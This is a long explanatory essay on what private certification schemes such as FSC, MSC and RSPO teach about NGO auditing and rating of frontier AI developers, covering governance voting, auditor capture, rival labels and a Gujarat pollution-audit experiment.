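# Lessons from private certification schemes for civil society oversight of AI developers

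## How private certification works, and its counterparts in AI

In private certification, a non-governmental body checks whether a firm or product meets a standard and, if it does, confirms this in writing. The tree symbol on a cardboard box, the blue fish on a tin of salmon and the Fairtrade mark on a packet of coffee all depend on this kind of certification. Forest owners and fishing fleets apply voluntarily, often because a large customer wants the certificate. Environmental, development and labour groups have helped build such schemes since the late 1980s, mostly because they wanted to change how companies behave and could not make laws.

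Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that want to oversee frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, are in a similar position. They can test products and publish their findings, but in most cases they can examine a company's internal workings only with its permission. The older certification schemes have already tried many of the arrangements these NGOs are now considering.

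### What a buyer cannot see

A shopper can judge a plank's colour in the shop and its strength after a year of use, but cannot tell from the plank whether the logger spared the old trees along the river. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, called such attributes credence qualities. They matter to buyers, who cannot evaluate them in normal use and would have to pay for further information to do so. Their example was the removal of an appendix, which is the right decision only if the organ is diseased. A good whose value lies largely in such qualities is a credence good.

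Honest producers of credence goods can lose their price premium because buyers cannot verify their claims. Suppose buyers will pay a premium $p$ per unit for wood that they believe comes from a well-managed forest, and good management costs the owner $c$ per unit, where $c$ is less than $p$. If nobody checks, a careless owner can make the same claim, collect the same premium and save $c$. Every owner therefore earns more by being careless, so buyers come to expect carelessness and stop paying the premium.

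Now suppose an auditor catches a careless applicant with probability $d$ and charges everyone the same fee. Before the fee, the careful owner earns $p - c$ and the careless one earns $(1-d)p$ on average, so careful management pays better only when $dp > c$. With a premium of $10 and a cost of $4, cheating is more profitable if the auditor catches three cheats in ten, but careful management is more profitable if the auditor catches half. This sketch leaves out fines and repeat visits, and it assumes that honest applicants always pass. Certification therefore does little to encourage careful management unless buyers value the certificate and the audit is strict.

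AI models have credence qualities too. A programmer can see whether a chatbot's code runs, but not whether the developer tested the model's usefulness to someone building a weapon, or how well the company guards the model against theft. Published documents are of limited help. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that these documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test or reveal whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

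In AI, unlike in timber, many of the people who bear the risks never bought anything from the developer, so they have no purchase to withhold. The counterpart of $p$ has to come from others, such as corporate customers, insurers, investors or governments.

### One certificate from start to finish

A forest owner who wants the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) label must meet FSC's forest standard. FSC is the scheme owner, the organisation that writes the standard and licenses the label. The standard is based on ten principles, which national versions spell out for local conditions. The first national version, for Sweden, dates from 1996–97.

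Certification bodies, rather than FSC itself, carry out the audits and issue the certificates under FSC's standard. These bodies are themselves checked through accreditation. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, defines certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system meets specific requirements, and accreditation as the formal recognition of the certification body. FSC set up a separate company, Accreditation Services International (ASI), in 2005 to run its accreditation, and the Marine Stewardship Council handed its own accreditation to ASI a year later.

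According to FSC's *Forest Management Certification*, the owner first selects an accredited certification body and applies, describing the steps taken to meet the requirements. The certification body then assesses the forest. At Preferred by Nature (2024), one such body, the assessment report goes through a quality review, and the client may comment on it before the certification decision. The owner also fills in a questionnaire for FSC and signs a trademark licence. After approval, the owner may sell the wood as certified. The certificate lasts five years, provided the owner passes an annual audit, called a surveillance visit.

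The wood then has to remain identifiable as certified until it reaches the shop. Sawmills, printers and furniture makers that use the label need their own chain-of-custody certificate, and FSC had issued more than 60,000 of these by 2024. The first product certified at every stage was a wooden spatula, sold in Britain in the mid-1990s.

### Why NGOs turned to markets

The Fairtrade label is older than FSC. According to Fairtrade International's *Celebrating 25 Years of Fairtrade Labelling*, the Dutch missionary Frans van der Hoff, the economist Nico Roozen and the development agency Solidaridad launched the Max Havelaar label in 1988, first for coffee from Mexico.

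After the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro ended without an agreement to stop deforestation, a group of environmentalists, businesses and community leaders decided to build a voluntary scheme, which became FSC. They held a first assembly in Toronto in 1993 and, according to FSC's *Our History*, founded the legal entity in Mexico in 1994.

The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) was founded after the collapse of the Grand Banks cod fishery off Newfoundland, which put 35,000 fishers and plant workers out of work in 1992. According to MSC's *Our History*, the conservation organisation WWF and the consumer goods company Unilever, then a leading seafood processor, signed a statement of intent in 1996 and launched the council in 1997. It became independent of both founders in 1999 (MSC 2018).

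SA8000, a standard for working conditions in factories, also dates from 1997. It came from a New York NGO, the Council on Economic Priorities, whose accreditation arm later became Social Accountability International. The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) is the youngest of the five. WWF founded it in 2004 with the Malaysian Palm Oil Association, Unilever, the vegetable oil producer AAK and the Swiss retailer Migros, according to RSPO's 20th-anniversary account. FSC and RSPO are multi-stakeholder initiatives, meaning that companies and NGOs, sometimes with unions, communities or governments, jointly govern the standard-setting body.

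The move to markets made sense for groups that had failed in negotiations. A forest treaty needs the agreement of the governments whose industries it would restrain, whereas a retailer can adopt a purchasing rule on its own, and its suppliers must then meet it or lose the sale. When Walmart committed in 2006 to buying all its fresh and frozen fish from MSC-certified sources, fishing fleets anywhere that wanted to sell to it had a reason to seek certification. Cashore (2002), in *Legitimacy and the Privatization of Environmental Governance*, called such arrangements non-state market-driven governance systems, whose supporters bypass state authority and use the supply chain to create incentives and force companies to comply. Certification also offered an alternative to boycotts of forest products, which had backfired by lowering the value of forest land, according to FSC's *Our History* on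 its US site.

It is debatable how independent these schemes were of the state. Kern (2004) saw FSC as a form of global governance that could be a complete alternative to governance through nation states. That description fits at least the fisheries scheme, MSC, poorly. In 2008 the Dutch government allocated €1 million for fishery assessment and certification, and British Columbia contributed CA$100,000. MSC had already aligned its programme with guidelines from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.

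Brundage and colleagues want governments to provide similar support in AI. They recommend that policymakers write audit requirements into public procurement, and that governments decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies. Either step would give developers a commercial reason to submit to an audit, much as Walmart's commitment did for fishing fleets.

### Audits, ratings and labels

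In *Assessing AI*, a study for the US non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) complains that people treat auditing, impact assessment, red-teaming (adversarial testing), evaluation and assurance as interchangeable. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whether the firm must consent, what the assessor sees and who uses the result.

An audit checks a firm against stated criteria using non-public information, so the auditor needs either the firm's cooperation or a law that obliges the firm to give access. This can give the auditor access to harvest plans and wage records or, in an AI company, to the training process, governance records and staff. Few people read the full findings. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the complete report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while outsiders receive a summary or a redacted version.

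A rating is a published score or grade that the firm cannot veto. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that seven outside reviewers graded nine AI companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), and that four of the companies had not answered the institute's survey. A rater sees less than an auditor does, only public material and whatever the firm volunteers. Journalists, legislators, investors and, presumably, the company's own staff read the ratings.

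A label is a mark that a firm may display to buyers once it has a certificate. The firm consents when it applies for the audit and again when it signs the licence to use the label. Buyers see only the mark, so they learn that the firm passed but not what else the auditor found.

Assessors with more independence tend to have less access. Bogen places assessments on a scale. At the low end, a company assesses itself, with privileged access to its own systems. In the middle, a credible and reasonably disinterested outsider verifies particular claims. At the high end, outsiders investigate whatever they like and describe their findings as they see fit. A certification audit belongs in the middle because the outsider gets access, but on terms the firm has accepted.

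The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes third-party assessment as a complement to internal safety work. It says the right mix depends on factors such as how close a model is to a capability threshold and how much expertise the developer has in-house. A law could ease the trade-off by giving auditors access that the company cannot refuse.

### The counterparts in AI

People discussing private oversight of AI developers most often mention six bodies, standards and proposals, which correspond to different parts of the certification chain.

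| Body or scheme | Nearest counterpart | Does the firm consent? | What the assessor sees | Who uses the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index | Rating | Not needed | Public material and survey answers | Press, public, policymakers |
| METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities | Auditor, without a certificate | Yes, for non-public access | Models and some internal information | Developers, policymakers, researchers |
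| AVERI, a non-profit that promotes frontier AI auditing | Adviser on standards for auditors | Not needed | Does not audit | Auditors, policymakers |
| ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems | Standard with certificates | Yes | Internal procedures and records | Corporate customers |
| AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the AI Underwriting Company | Standard with certificates | Yes | Safeguards and test results | Corporate customers, insurers |
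| Independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or approves | Certification body with legal backing | Depends on the law | Depends on the law | Governments, courts, customers |

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026, arguing, as Fortune (2026) put it, that AI companies should not grade their own homework. AVERI is not itself an auditor. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls it a think tank that is trying to make third-party auditing of frontier AI effective and universal.

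ISO/IEC 42001 comes closest to the full chain found in forest certification, with a published standard, accredited certification bodies and certificates. But it is a process standard, which requires a company to have procedures in place, rather than a performance standard, which requires it to achieve certain results. So a company can hold the certificate without anyone having shown that its most capable model is safe.

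The gaps in the table exist partly because AI certification is new. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, drew on interviews with experts in fields from aerospace to sustainability. It reported that certification was consistently among the last parts of a governance system to mature, after principles, standards and methods of checking. ISO/IEC 42001 was still awaiting approval at the time.

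A harder problem is that AI systems can change quickly. An FSC certificate can run for five years with annual visits because forests change slowly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it. They want each finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them fails.

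### Capture

Capture occurs when an oversight body shifts towards the interests of the firms it oversees. It can happen in several ways, and does not require bribery or even bad faith.

One way companies influence a scheme is by holding seats in its governance, which lets them help decide what it requires. RSPO's *Who we are* lists seven stakeholder groups, of which five are commercial (growers, processors and traders, manufacturers, retailers, and banks and investors) and two consist of NGOs. The commercial majority matters less than the count suggests, because RSPO works by consensus and a determined minority of either kind can hold out. MSC removed one obvious channel of influence when it broke with its founders in 1999.

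Under the client-pays model, the audited firm chooses and pays its auditor, as forest owners do in forest certification. If honest auditors differ slightly in strictness and firms drift towards the lenient ones, the average audit becomes weaker even though no auditor has changed its standards. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to prevent AI companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also call for disclosure of financial ties and an urgent search for other ways to pay auditors.

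Firms also hold the information that auditors need. Brundage and colleagues found that AI developers usually grant access to non-public material through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. An auditor who hopes for future access therefore has a reason to be agreeable. As part of the remedy, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting auditors define their own measures instead of confirming the ones the company picked.

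The remaining way developers can influence assessors is through their careers. Few people can judge a frontier model, and working for a developer is the obvious way to learn how. Brundage's years at OpenAI are part of what qualifies him to design audits. But an assessor who expects to work for a developer next may hesitate to offend it, so he and his colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions between assessors and developers.

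Three decades of private certification have had mixed results. *Multi-Interest Self-Governance through Global Product Certification Programs*, a paper mainly on forestry, reports surprisingly large effects on operating practices, but CDEI notes that some sustainability schemes had no impact because users did not recognise them. Changed practices are also weaker evidence that certification works than healthier forests or safer factories would be, and firms that seek a certificate may have been better run to begin with (a selection effect).

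## Who writes the standard, and how rival schemes affect it

An auditor can only check a firm against existing rules. In forest certification, the companies that must obey the rules help write them, along with groups that used to campaign against those companies, so the voting procedure determines how much either side can get. Scheme owners also have to consider rival schemes, because a forest owner who finds one standard too strict may be able to get a certificate under another.

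### Three chambers with equal votes

FSC has more than 1,000 members, divided into three chambers. Companies that grow, process or sell wood join the economic chamber. Trade unions, Indigenous organisations and development groups join the social chamber, and conservation groups join the environmental chamber. FSC's *Statutes* place certification bodies in the economic chamber, where they can vote on the rules they audit against, although they cannot sit on the board.

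According to FSC's *Governance*, each chamber holds a third of the vote however many members it has, split equally between members from the global North and the global South. Within each of the six resulting sub-chambers, organisations hold 90% of the vote and individuals 10%, so the organisations in one sub-chamber hold ⅓ × ½ × 90%, or 15%, of the whole vote. If 30 northern conservation groups shared that 15%, each would have 0.5%, while 300 northern companies sharing their 15% would have 0.05% each. Signing up 300 more timber firms would dilute the votes of the industry's existing members without increasing its total share.

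Members set FSC's direction by passing motions at a general assembly, which normally meets every three years. Under the rules that FSC (2025) drew up for its assembly in Panama City, the proposer of a motion had three minutes to speak, FSC staff gave their assessment of it, other members had two minutes each, and then everyone voted, in the room, online or through a proxy. A motion passes only if it meets three conditions:

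1. Members holding more than half of the voting power in each chamber take part.
2. A majority of the votes in each chamber is in favour.
3. Two thirds of all votes, weighted as above, are in favour.

Abstentions count towards the first condition but not the other two. A motion with 60% support in every chamber fails because 60% is less than two thirds. A motion with unanimous support in two chambers but only 49% in the third also fails, despite having about 83% of the total vote. Half of one chamber, a sixth of the total vote, can therefore stop any proposal. FSC treats a motion that meets all three conditions as having consensus, which it defines as the absence of sustained opposition rather than unanimity.

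Companies used this veto at the assembly in Bali in October 2022. The voting figures come from *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting*, by Earthsight, a campaign group that investigates illegal logging. One motion would have required tracing wood through the supply chain, to stop traders from passing off uncertified timber as certified. It won 74% of the total vote and 90% of the environmental chamber, but the economic chamber voted 54 to 46 against it. Since the chambers weigh the same, about 86% of the social chamber must have been in favour, and the opponents in the economic chamber blocked the motion with only 18% of the total vote. Another motion would have stopped companies from advertising a chain-of-custody certificate unless they actually handled some certified wood. It won 69% overall, but 74% of the economic chamber voted against it. FSC's *Motions Outcome*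 lists both motions as failed.

Earthsight overstates the veto in one case. The motion on the culture at FSC's headquarters, which Earthsight says the economic chamber vetoed, won only 52% overall and would have fallen short of the two-thirds majority it needed anyway. The veto also protects NGOs. The other two chambers blocked a change to the rules for expelling members that had 73% support in the economic chamber and that Earthsight saw as a threat to groups that had criticised FSC in public.

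By 2025, supporters of traceability were proposing a "roadmap" for a digital information and volume control system, and FSC lists this version among the motions that passed in Panama that year. It took three years to get from a blocked requirement to an agreed plan for one. Members voted on 36 motions that week, and FSC names 16 that passed. The full list in FSC's *Motions Outcomes* includes a proposal for a fourth chamber, for Indigenous peoples, but it is not one of the 16.

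### Who drafts the text

A motion sets a direction, and someone else has to draft the requirements. FSC (2023) describes three procedures for writing FSC's international requirements. For a policy, FSC convenes a working group balanced across the six sub-chambers and consults the public, and the board makes the final decision. To revise an existing standard, FSC normally convenes a group of experts, and a Policy and Standards Committee decides. For urgent matters, the Director General decides. In each case, a process lead appointed by FSC manages the drafting. The chambers' equal votes therefore affect FSC's policies more directly than many of the detailed rules its auditors apply.

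FSC's normal procedures are slow. A public consultation lasts at least 60 days, except in special circumstances. FSC then publishes a new requirement six months before it takes effect, and companies have another 18 months to comply. The deadline for compliance is therefore two years after publication, not counting the time spent on drafting. The urgent procedure shortens the notice period to three months.

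Anyone may comment on a draft, but the people who do don't represent everyone affected. FSC's *Synopsis of 2nd consultation comments* (2023), on a revision of this same drafting procedure, counted 38 respondents. Fifteen held certificates, about half came from Europe, and most of the FSC members among them belonged to the economic chamber. Global Sustain's *Members Needed* (2021) carried an FSC notice reopening applications for a working group on risk assessment, which could not start work because too few people from the environmental and social chambers had applied. A company with a certificate at stake can pay someone to read drafts, while an NGO has to take the hours from its other work, and voting weights do not change that.

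FSC has tried to fix this with money. When it began rewriting its core forest standard in 2025, it planned a working group of six, one from each sub-chamber. It offered members the possibility of a stipend, according to FSC Canada's *Public Consultations on PCI Revision* (2025).

### Schemes that industry founded

FSC's main competitors came from forest owners and the timber industry. European forest owners set up the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC) as an alternative to FSC. PEFC endorses national schemes instead of applying one global standard. One scheme it endorses, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), grew out of the American forest products industry's trade association.

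The fullest comparison of such bodies' boards is *The New Regulators?* (2017), by the Duke Human Rights Center and MSI Integrity, a US non-profit that studies multi-stakeholder initiatives. It catalogued 45 initiatives. In three of them, industry representatives on the main decision-making body outnumbered those of any other group by at least four to one, and no voting rule made up for it. The three were PEFC, RSPO and a scheme for toy factories. A PEFC board with that composition could adopt a rule that every NGO on it opposed, which FSC's chambers make impossible. At RSPO, consensus decision-making softens the imbalance, as the previous section noted.

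Civil society had the most seats in 18 of the 43 initiatives for which the researchers could compare numbers, and industry had the most in 16. A scheme's governance can also change after its founding. SFI is on MSI Integrity's list, which includes only initiatives whose rules require more than one kind of stakeholder on the main decision-making body.

### The verdict on 40 initiatives, and a reply

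MSI Integrity began in 2010 as a project of Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. It says that over ten years its staff interviewed hundreds of people, analysed more than 1,500 pages of procedures and policies, observed initiatives' meetings and held or joined almost 50 events. *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) presents MSI Integrity's conclusions about 40 international standard-setting initiatives, including FSC, PEFC, SFI, MSC, RSPO and Fairtrade International.

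Of the initiatives that publish the membership of their main decision-making body, 98% had both companies and civil society on it. Only 13% had anyone from the affected populations, such as farm workers or people living near a mine, and these people never held a majority. Initiatives relied on NGOs to speak for these groups, but the NGOs were short of money, disagreed with each other, and generally needed the companies' support to pass a major reform.

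The standards reflected who took part in writing them. Of the eight prominent supply-chain initiatives that MSI Integrity examined closely, more than half mentioned a living or fair wage, but only one required employers to pay a living wage by a fixed date. Only two recognised the need for responsible purchasing, although brands help to cause abuses in their suppliers' factories when they demand very low prices or short deadlines. Most of the duties, and often the costs of certification, fell on producers in poorer countries. Shoppers would be unlikely to guess this, since over three quarters of the initiatives use a word like "sustainable" or "fair" in their name or mission.

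Almost a third of the initiatives had no grievance procedure of their own. In the previous five years, only five of the 20 oldest had directly measured their effects on the people they were meant to protect.

MSI Integrity concluded that the "grand experiment" of multi-stakeholder initiatives had failed. It considers them useful for learning, dialogue and building trust, but not fit for protecting human rights, and says governments should treat the existence of one as a sign that a law is missing.

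The counts of seats and procedures are good evidence of what these bodies have on paper. The word "failed" depends more on judgement. MSI Integrity did not compare certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones, and if few initiatives have measured their effects, we still know little about what those effects were. Still, these bodies advertise their benefits and had up to three decades to gather evidence, so it seems fair to expect them to have more of it.

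Bennett Freeman replied in a series that MSI Integrity ran jointly with the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic. He was speaking for himself, and as an interested party, having co-founded the Global Network Initiative, which deals with online expression and privacy, and sat on the boards of two other initiatives. Freeman argued that it was too early to give up on such bodies. Their founders had wanted to supplement governments that could not or would not act, not to replace them, so he thought it unfair to fault the initiatives for failing to do a government's job. He also pointed out that it is hard to show that an abuse did not happen.

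Freeman conceded that the Fair Labor Association, which covers clothing factories, had no trade unions on its board, and that the initiative on security guards at oil and mining sites lacked transparency. He wanted each body to confront its weaknesses, admit more members from poorer countries and press governments to act.

MSI Integrity and Freeman both think voluntary schemes need laws alongside them, but they disagree about whether the schemes can reform themselves. MSI Integrity argues that they mostly cannot, because reform needs the votes of the companies it would constrain. Freeman replies that the initiatives should be self-critical, but does not say who would outvote a company that disagreed. The traceability vote in Bali supports MSI Integrity, and the roadmap that passed three years later modestly supports Freeman.

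The Global Network Initiative is the only one of the 40 that MSI Integrity classes under technology. Freeman describes its standards as covering only how companies respond when governments demand censorship or user data. They do not cover the companies' own content moderation or commercial use of personal data. Companies and NGOs could presumably agree more easily on rules against a common opponent than on rules that would have constrained the companies' business. NGOs negotiating with AI developers could expect to agree much more easily on resisting theft by foreign spies, for example, than on when to delay a release.

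### Why agreement tends to produce process standards

In a body where each side can block the other, a standard that requires results is much harder to pass than one that requires procedures. If a standard limits how much waste a paper mill may discharge, every mill above the limit knows what the rule will cost it and has a reason to vote no. If the standard instead requires each mill to have a waste policy and a person in charge of it, no mill is shut out, and environmental groups can hope the policy will lead to improvements.

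The best-known result of this kind of bargaining is ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management systems. It requires a company to adopt an environmental policy, set objectives, assign responsibilities, check its progress and correct problems, but it sets no limit on pollution. Two mills on the same river can both be certified while one discharges ten times as much as the other, provided both have the system in place and commit to obeying the law and improving. National standards bodies from around the world have to agree on an ISO text, and a discharge limit that suited mills in one country would be trivial or impossible to meet in another.

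Process rules can also be weak in less obvious ways. The flaws MSI Integrity says weaken standards include ambiguous language, optional clauses and procedures too vague to change anything. All of these help a divided committee agree, because each side can read the text as it likes.

Process standards have advantages. An auditor can check records in a few days, while the health of a forest may take decades to change and depends partly on the weather. The drift toward process standards is not inevitable. FSC's 2025 assembly passed a motion on large areas of undisturbed forest, titled "Moving beyond fixed thresholds to outcome-based conservation". But a fixed threshold is easy to check, and replacing it with outcomes will loosen the rule if nobody measures them.

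AI probably needs a mixture of performance standards and management-system standards. *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* (Faveri, Auld and Renckens, 2024) notes that AI systems differ so much between industries and uses that performance standards can be impractical, which is one argument for auditing a company's management system instead, for example against ISO/IEC 42001. For catastrophic risks, measuring the outcome would also mean waiting for the catastrophe to happen. An NGO can still set a performance standard for something that comes earlier. It could require, for example, that a skilled team given a fixed number of hours fail to get weapons instructions out of a model, a test that a company with excellent paperwork can still fail.

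### Choosing between a strict label and a lax one

The arithmetic of the previous section had one label and honest or careless owners. Now let there be two labels, with auditors who catch every cheat. The strict label earns a premium of $p_S$ per cubic metre of wood and costs the owner $c_S$ to meet. The lax label earns $p_L$ and costs $c_L$. An owner for whom both are profitable chooses the strict label only if

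$$p_S - p_L > c_S - c_L$$

so the extra premium has to exceed the extra cost.

The costs differ between owners. Suppose the strict label earns $10 and there are three owners of equal size: a public forest that is already well run, a family company with average practices, and a plantation firm that would have to change a lot to qualify.

| Owner | Cost, strict | Cost, lax | Profit, strict | Profit, lax, if it earns $5 | Profit, lax, if it earns $7 |
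|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public forest | $3 | $1 | $7 | $4 | $6 |
| Family company | $6 | $2 | $4 | $3 | $5 |
| Plantation firm | $12 | $4 | –$2 | $1 | $3 |

Suppose each strict certificate adds 10 units of forest protection and each lax one adds 3. If only the strict label exists, the public forest and the family company join it, which gives 20 units. If a lax label appears and earns $5, these two keep the strict label and the plantation firm joins the lax scheme, so protection rises to 23. But if the lax label earns $7, the family company also switches to it, and protection falls to 16.

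The same lax scheme can either bring in firms that would otherwise have done nothing or take firms away from a strict scheme, depending on how well buyers can tell the two labels apart. It takes firms away when the labels look alike and buyers pay almost the same for products carrying either one.

The strict scheme can respond by relaxing its rules. If this lowers the family company's cost to $4.50, the company earns $5.50 and comes back. If the relaxed standard gives 8 units of protection instead of 10, and buyers still pay $10, total protection is 8 + 8 + 3 = 19, compared with 16 if the scheme had kept its rules. So a scheme owner who cares only about forests may have a good reason to weaken the standard. But the lax scheme can then cut its own costs, and buyers may eventually notice and pay less.

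Competition between schemes can also raise standards. If a few large buyers accept only the strict label, the lax scheme has to tighten its rules or lose those customers. Walmart, for instance, named a particular scheme, the MSC, in its commitment to certified fish.

Forest schemes provide evidence of the temptation to relax standards, though one case cannot settle which way rivalry has pushed them overall. Until 2022, FSC refused to certify plantations on land that companies had cleared of natural forest after 1994. In Bali that year, its members moved the cutoff to 2020. Paper and pulp companies had lobbied for the change for years, and the Rainforest Action Network, a campaign group, called it a "massive risk" to FSC's reputation. The motion still won large majorities in all three chambers, including 90% of the environmental chamber. According to Earthsight, supporters reasoned that companies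 wanting the label could be made to compensate the communities they had harmed. As in the example, the scheme accepted a weaker standard to bring in more firms, and members who cared about forests supported it. Whether the trade-off was worthwhile depends on how much compensation companies pay.

Fear of losing clients can also block reform. Earthsight reports that when FSC discussed changing how companies pay their auditors, it cited the risk of poor uptake and higher certification costs as the main obstacles.

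It is also hard to compare how strict two standards are. A forestry scheme can add a chapter on workers' rights and relax its limit on clear-felling in the same revision. The revised standard could then seem stricter or weaker, depending on whether an observer counts the topics it covers or looks at how much felling it allows.

One defence against rival schemes weakening their standards is a shared set of minimum requirements. ISEAL, an umbrella organisation for sustainability schemes, has a code of good practice for how its members set standards, check compliance and make claims. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) aims to follow ISEAL's rules when it drafts its own. But the code mostly governs process, so it can rule out a sham consultation while leaving each scheme to set its own limit on clear-felling.

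Faveri and colleagues expect the same kind of race among organisations that train AI auditors. The International Association of Privacy Professionals and the International Algorithmic Auditors Association had both launched certificate programmes by 2024, and Faveri and colleagues thought more would follow, competing on price and speed at the expense of quality. They want governments to set minimum requirements for training. A corporate customer buying AI products that asks only whether a supplier is certified treats ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 as equivalent, and will reward whichever certificate is cheaper to obtain.

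### Whose criteria should an NGO use for AI developers?

Frontier AI developers mostly write the rules by which others judge them. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. Each company drafts, approves and can amend its own framework, and several companies have weakened earlier pledges. The equivalent in forestry would be each logging company writing its own definition of good management and changing it between audits. An NGO that wants to audit or rate developers can adopt these promises as its criteria, use a standard that the industry has agreed on, or write its own.

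An auditor can hold a developer to its own promises. The developer can hardly call them unreasonable, so it has less to object to when the auditor checks whether it kept its word. The public can also easily understand a broken promise. But vague promises are the easiest to keep. Suppose one developer promises to test whether each model gives help with weapons before release and to let outsiders repeat the tests, then skips the outside tests once. A competitor promises only to "consider" such risks, and does. The careful developer fails and the vague one passes. If that result affects sales or reputation, both companies will have a reason to make their promises vague.

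An NGO can fix some of this by keeping every version of a company's framework, auditing against the strictest one published, and asking the company to explain each clause it has dropped. This discourages companies from weakening their commitments. It doesn't help with a company that never promised much, and it may discourage new developers from making ambitious promises. Illinois's approach to AI audits has the same weakness because it also judges firms against their own frameworks.

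If AI developers agree on a shared standard, customers can compare them, and the engineers who write it know what is technically feasible. A company may also find it harder to abandon a rule that its competitors still follow. But the standard will only be as strict as reluctant members accept, and the small number of frontier developers makes this worse. FSC's economic chamber has so many members that no single company can control it. If six AI developers formed an economic chamber under FSC's voting rules, with equal votes, any three of them could block every change. The largest might also favour expensive procedures that smaller competitors cannot afford, which would make the standard stricter without necessarily making any model safer.

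Adding NGO and public chambers would help keep industry from passing weak rules on its own, but it would not stop industry from blocking strong ones. It is also unclear who would sit in the chamber for affected people. Farm workers can elect a delegate, at least in principle, but a dangerous AI model could put almost anyone at risk. If initiatives with identifiable workers and villagers mostly left them out, an AI scheme is likely to do worse unless it reserves seats from the start, perhaps for unions, consumer groups and people chosen by lot.

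When the NGO writes the criteria, as with the Safety Index, no company has a veto. The NGO can demand results as well as procedures, and it can revise a criterion in weeks, whereas FSC normally takes years. However, a developer that dislikes the criteria can refuse to cooperate, which limits the NGO's access. The NGO also has to defend its thresholds. Faveri and colleagues ask whether an AI system should pass at 50%, 80% or 81%, and an NGO that cannot explain its choice will look arbitrary. Developers may then endorse a friendlier rater, which would restart the competition between strict and lax labels.

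Purchasing rules that name the NGO's criteria would ease the access problem, as Walmart's commitment did for MSC. Without such rules, it is probably better for the NGO to use two sets of criteria and score them separately. It can audit a developer against the developer's strictest published promises, since the company has some reason to open its files for that audit, and use public evidence to rate all developers against the NGO's own criteria. Publishing the two results side by side would let readers see when a company has kept all its promises because it made so few.

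## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the client-pays model, an auditor who finds too many problems may lose the client. Pride in the work and fear of exposure encourage auditors to be thorough. Which incentives are stronger depends partly on money, and a short calculation shows how.

### When leniency pays

Suppose a client drops an auditor who reports a serious fault and keeps one who overlooks it. The auditor makes a profit of $\pi$ a year from this client, could keep the contract for $T$ more years, and discounts future income at a rate $r$. Overlooking the fault is then worth

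$$V = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi}{(1+r)^t}$$

Let $q$ be the probability that someone discovers the false report, and $L$ the cost to the auditor if that happens, in fines, damages and lost business. An auditor who cares only about money is lenient when

$$V > qL$$

If the profit is $20,000 a year, the contract could run for five more years, and the discount rate is 10%, then $V$ is about $75,800. If discovery would cost the auditor $1 million and one false report in twenty is discovered, the expected cost of lying is $50,000, which is less than $V$, so the auditor gains by being lenient. Honest reporting is more profitable once the chance of discovery passes 7.6%.

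A rule that forces the client to change auditors after two more years cuts $V$ to about $34,700, which is enough to make this auditor honest. Doubling the chance of discovery is also enough, because it raises the expected cost to $100,000. If an outsider assigns the auditor and the client can't drop the auditor, $V$ falls to zero. The client might then try a bribe, but it would have to offer more than $qL$.

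This is a crude model. Some clients keep a strict auditor because switching is inconvenient, and if half of them did, leniency would be worth only $37,900. But leniency could also be worth more, because a reputation for it attracts new clients, and an auditor who has agreed on the result in advance can save money by skipping the tests.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays its own audit firm. Auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the waste water and the boiler chimney, and send their report to the plant and the state's pollution control board.

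The safeguards were strong on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate from the board every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running. An auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work. But the board considered the reports so unreliable that it reviewed them mostly as a formality, so $q$ in the formula was close to zero. Even a small future fee therefore made leniency worthwhile, and the three-year limit can't have helped much.

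Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe what happened when they and the board changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose the plants at random, which left 233 under new rules and 240 under the old ones, for the audit years 2009 and 2010. The new rules had four parts:

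- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study.
- Staff from engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, without warning. Half of these back-checks took place within ten days of the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

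Near the end of the second year, the colleges also measured a sample of plants audited under the old rules. Those plants' auditors did not know the colleges might do this.

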